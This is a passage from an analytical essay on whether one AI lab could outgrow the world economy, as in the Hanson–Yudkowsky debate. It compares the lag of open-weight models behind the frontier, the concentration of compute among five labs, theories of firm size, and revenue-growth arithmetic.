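It is unclear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. Epoch AI put the general lag at three months in October 2025, so it has widened slightly since then. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the lag in hacking skills was 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On AISI's 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a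 human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. Epoch AI's October 2026 figure for the hacking lag, based on GLM-5.3, is 6 to 7 months.

Kimi K3 is the strongest case for a smaller gap. In July 2026 it ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up and that the usual estimate of six to eight months no longer held (Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*). But Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on only 12 of Moonshot's own 35 benchmarks, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* A joint test by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) also found it well below the latest frontier models at hacking. The best short description is still "some months behind", and the number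 of months depends on the skill.

### Use by American companies

Benchmarks can exaggerate how useful a model is, so adoption provides a separate check. DeepSeek-R1 caused a sensation in January 2025, but almost nobody used it for economically valuable work, according to Cloutier, Kan and colleagues in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026). They judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

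The congressional investigation found Chinese models in ordinary use at American firms. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. The models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts, and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash, a delivery company, had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything, so spending figures greatly understate this kind of spread.

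Chinese models processed 119.1 trillion tokens (words or word fragments) in one week of November on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers use many companies' models, according to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). They had led the marketplace for 29 weeks. But OpenRouter attracts customers who compare prices, and its figures exclude direct use of ChatGPT or Claude. Adoption shows that cheap models are good enough for a great deal of work, but not that they match the frontier.

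### Why a lag of months may mislead

Followers often do better on public tests than on private ones, as DeepSeek did in CAISI's evaluation. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Tests may also overstate the gap, because evaluators often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, some of which may serve degraded versions. CAISI avoided this problem by running the models on its own cloud servers, and still found that DeepSeek lagged by eight months.

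Closed labs' lead could be larger than release dates suggest, because some of their models are not yet public. For example, if a closed lab holds its best model for three months before release and an open-weight developer waits two weeks, a gap of four months between the releases would mean the models were ready six and a half months apart.

Outside tests of withheld models are rare, but CAISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release in April 2026. It scored 57% on a test of building software exploits, against 41% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out the same month, and 21% for GLM-5.2. But it was barely ahead of GPT-5.5 on PortBench, and behind it on a set of hacking puzzles. In September, five months later, an American lab reported that Z.ai's newest model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. In this case,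 withholding the model did not give Anthropic a lasting lead. OpenAI's unreleased model with a record-low pretraining loss is harder to judge, because no outside tests show how far ahead it is.

The same lag also matters more when progress is faster. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* measures a model's hacking ability by how long people need for the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate. The best closed models managed tasks of about 3.1 hours, and the open-weight model GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind. The ratio between two models' task lengths is 2 raised to the power of the lag divided by the doubling time. Task length has doubled every 9.8 months on average since 2019, and at that pace a model 5.7 months behind would manage tasks of about 2.1 hours. At the pace since 2024, with a doubling every 5.7 months, it would manage about an hour and a half. If progress became twice as fast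 again, it would manage about 46 minutes.

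## How far computing power and money are concentrated in a few firms

The most serious objection to Hanson's forecast is that very few companies make advances first, even though those advances may spread within months. His forecast depends on many developers being able to afford to make improvements, and only a handful of firms can now pay to train a frontier model.

### How training became so expensive

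In 2018 OpenAI trained its first GPT model in a month on eight graphics processors, which would have cost a few thousand dollars to rent. Training GPT-3, released in 2020, took more than a thousand times as many arithmetic operations as that first model, or about 10^23 according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* The cloud company Lambda estimated that training it would cost about $4.6 million. GPT-4, released in 2023, cost more than $100 million, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

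Labs now disclose little about individual models, so the best guide to their costs is their total spending on compute. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone (You, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). OpenAI spent about $16 billion in 2025 and planned to spend $50 billion in 2026 (Epoch AI, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, 2026). Besides training, these budgets cover experiments and serving customers. In 2024 OpenAI used most of its research compute on experiments rather than final training runs, so a newcomer has to pay for much more than one run.

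The cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. Astral Codex Ten says training methods become three times as efficient each year, and Epoch AI says chips become about 30% more cost-effective. Together, these gains cut the cost by a factor of about four a year. A developer two years behind the frontier would pay about a fifteenth of what the leader paid, but one six months behind would still pay about half. Falling costs alone therefore do not explain how Chinese developers have stayed within months of the leaders, and published methods and distillation probably helped.

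### Who owns the chips, and who uses them

The supply chain is narrowest at the bottom. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all the advanced AI chips designed outside China, including Nvidia's and Google's. Nvidia's chips make up most of the world's AI compute, and Epoch AI estimates that about half of its revenue from flagship AI chips in 2023–2025 came from five customers. These are the "hyperscalers", the companies with the largest data centres: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. They owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Google alone holds about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, mostly on chips of its own design, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*

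Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on data centres and other capital equipment in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, puts projected 2026 spending by these four and Oracle at more than $800 billion, up from $97 billion in 2020. That spending would, for the first time, exceed the cash their operations bring in. A one-gigawatt data-centre campus costs about $41 billion.

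How chips are used matters more than who owns them in judging whether one project is pulling ahead of the others. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, while Google and Meta divide theirs between AI research, advertising and other work.

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which squares each firm's percentage market share and adds the results. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and ten equal firms score 10 × 10² = 1,000. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. The table applies the index to estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which expresses each lab's computing power as an equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

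| Lab | Compute used, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | Share of the five | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28.4% | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 25.8% | 668 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19.4% | 377 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 16.3% | 264 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 10.0% | 101 |
| Total | 6,127,000 | 100% | 2,219 |

The five labs' compute shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 2,219, above the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market in the 2023 US merger guidelines. A market of 4.5 equal firms would have the same score (10,000 divided by 2,219 is about 4.5). If one lab had 80% of the compute and the other four had 5% each, the index would be 6,500. The compute estimates are rough, and the ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have had the most.

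The result also depends heavily on what counts as the market. The five labs probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Their shares would add only about 325 points to the index if the market included all of the roughly 16 million H100 equivalents then in operation. But much of the remaining compute was used for things like advertising systems, not for competing to build the most capable model. The higher figure is therefore the better guide to concentration at the frontier, although it leaves out the Chinese developers.

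Computing power may become more concentrated. In a simple illustration, Epoch AI supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple theirs each year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the chip industry. For the two labs to keep quadrupling their compute, world spending on AI data centres would have to more than double every year, from already close to $1 trillion. This supports Hanson's view that a project depends on the economy around it, because even the largest lab must buy its chips, power and buildings from other firms.

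Some of those other firms compete with Anthropic. Google is one of them, yet Google and Amazon are to supply Anthropic with 11 gigawatts of capacity, according to 龙's *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI*. SpaceX, which owns another of the five labs, rents servers to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, and either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. Hanson listed this kind of interdependence among the factors that narrow gaps between competitors.

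An early lead in compute has not guaranteed a lead in sales. Anthropic's cloud bill was a little over 40% of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025, but its annualised revenue had passed OpenAI's by the summer of 2026. OpenAI still planned to have more compute than Anthropic, with a target of 30 gigawatts by 2030. Early advantages in this industry seem to build on themselves enough to keep most newcomers out, but so far they have not protected the leader from its closest rivals.

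### Why firms grow, and why they stop

In the 2019 Overcoming Bias post *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson compared the fear of a dominant AI with Marx and Engels's prediction that one monopolist would dominate each industry, and that these monopolists would merge into a few firms that ran everything. Hanson said most scholars now reject the idea that unregulated firms would become so large, and he thought people who worried about AI were repeating the mistake.

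Hanson explained this by the choice firms face between making something and buying it. A firm does better to make something itself when it must coordinate the work closely with its main decisions, or when it would struggle to write a useful contract with a supplier. Without such reasons, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. He added that some policies make technology firms larger than they would otherwise be. For example, big firms can more easily bear the fixed costs of complying with regulation, and governments tax trade between firms but not within them.

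The post was partly a defence of Eric Drexler, an engineer who expected advanced AI to consist of many narrow services, often from separate companies. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that systems trained as a whole usually beat systems assembled from parts, and he expected a single general agent to do better at most tasks. Shah has been closer to the truth so far, but several firms now sell a general product, so supplying one does not require a monopoly.

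Hanson's make-or-buy rule describes the labs fairly well. They train models in-house, where the data, experiments and design have to fit together, and they rent computing power, which is easy to measure and price. This division is changing, however, as Anthropic has begun building its own data centres.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, challenge the assumption that past limits on firm size will last. They start from Friedrich Hayek's argument that no central planner can run an economy, because much of the knowledge this requires is in the heads of people on the spot. Powerful AI could turn more of that knowledge into records that a head office can use, and let the head office process far more of it.

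In their simplest model, a headquarters and two local managers decide who should own the local assets. λ is the factor by which joint direction multiplies the payoff from a manager's extra effort, and α is the share of the original payoff the manager could get without headquarters. Central ownership strengthens the manager's incentive by (λ − 1)/6 but weakens it by α/2, because the manager can no longer leave with the assets. Central ownership is therefore certain to be better when λ > 1 + 3α.

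A second version has N managers and a headquarters that can handle only K of their businesses at once. The condition for central ownership to be sure to win becomes λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)). With ten businesses and α = 0.2, coordination has to multiply the payoff by about 2.5 if headquarters can handle five of them, but only by about 1.25 if AI lets it handle all ten.

The historical evidence is consistent with this. Walmart linked its shops to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each shop would stock. The four largest American retailers had less than 15% of sales in the 1970s and have more than 40% today. Across the American private sector, the share of the four largest firms in an industry has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. But these trends reflect older information technology, and the concentration they show is far short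 of Marx's monopolies. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also accept that AI may handle rare situations badly, that laws may require local control, and that better access to head-office knowledge could help branches manage on their own.

Hanson and these critics use much the same theory but make different guesses about the inputs. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig have the better case about the direction of change, because Hanson relies on a history in which only people could manage firms. However, their model predicts larger firms in many industries, including those that merely use AI. Even if the economy came to consist of a few giant retailers, banks and AI labs, no single project would have outgrown everyone else.

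### One firm against the world economy

Hanson measured a takeover by something close to economic output, so we can ask how long one firm's revenue would take to match world output. Let R be the firm's yearly revenue and W be world output, with yearly growth factors gR and gW. Revenue matches output after t years, when R × gR^t = W × gW^t, which gives t = ln(W/R) / ln(gR/gW).

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, or 2,400 times as much. The table assumes that world output grows by 5% a year, including inflation.

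| Yearly growth in revenue | Years to reach 1% of world output | Years to equal world output |
|---|---|---|
| Triples | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Doubles | 4.9 | 12.1 |
| 50% | 8.9 | 21.8 |
| 25% | 18.2 | 44.6 |

In the first row, for example, ln(2,400) is 7.78 and ln(3/1.05) is 1.05, so t is 7.4 years. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) does a similar calculation for the frontier AI industry and gets about six years. It calls this an unreasonable forecast, because growth normally slows as products mature and a firm runs out of new customers. It describes how revenue typically triples in a year at first, then doubles, then grows by 50%, and eventually by 20–30%. But this slowdown had not appeared by August 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue had grown 3.5-fold since the start of the year, to $105 billion.

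OpenAI's part of that growth has since stalled. Its annualised revenue in late November was about the same as two months earlier. Had it been on course to triple in a year, the figure would have risen by a fifth, to $60 billion. The reported reasons include a poor reception for its GPT-6.2 model. Two months is too short to establish a trend, and annualised revenue is an informal figure that extends a recent period's sales over a full year. Still, customers can evidently choose not to spend more with a leading lab when they do not like its latest model.

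Revenue also exaggerates a firm's share of the economy, because world output counts only value added, which is what a firm sells minus what it buys from other firms. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Compute cost 58% of that, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026), which leaves at most about $7 billion of value added. If the same proportion held for OpenAI and its revenue tripled every year, its value added would reach the level of world output about ten months later than its revenue would.

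Revenue could understate a lab's power if the lab kept its best models for its own use, as Hanson's imaginary UberTool did with its tools. Sales figures can therefore show that no lab is growing past the world economy through ordinary sales, but a sudden advance inside a lab might not appear in them. The labs do sell models close to their best, and they need the revenue to pay for compute, so the UberTool strategy would be hard for them to follow for long.

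The building boom has had a surprisingly small effect on output so far. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that data-centre construction had raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. These figures leave out any productivity gains from using AI, which he thinks are beginning to appear but are still small. One reason for the small effect is that most of the equipment is imported, and imports do not add to American output. The imports are also a sign of how widely the spending spreads, since much of what the American firms pay goes to suppliers abroad.

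### What the size of the leading labs means for the debate

Yudkowsky expected a small team with the right insight, not a giant company, to build the most capable AI, and thought a 2008 desktop might be powerful enough. A desktop that performed 100 billion operations a second would have needed about 30,000 years to train GPT-3. His guess was about running a well-designed mind, not training one by today's methods, so a much more efficient design could still show that such a desktop is enough. But Astral Codex Ten finds that the kind of shift he expected had not occurred by 2026, and that AI has improved since 2020 through giant data centres and steady gains in efficiency.

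Five labs of broadly similar size are a poor match for the large community of developers Hanson forecast, even though his list of competitive factors allowed for unequal resources. The concentration of compute also weakens his 2014 argument that the outside world can innovate faster than a small project. OpenAI's revenue is still tiny compared with world output, but the company used 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and compute matters more for improving AI. OpenAI is no longer small enough to guarantee that the outside world can innovate faster. It is still constrained because Google DeepMind and Anthropic have resources on the same scale, and because it relies on suppliers who also serve its rivals. If one lab came to use most of the world's AI compute, Hanson's case would lose much of the support these constraints provide.
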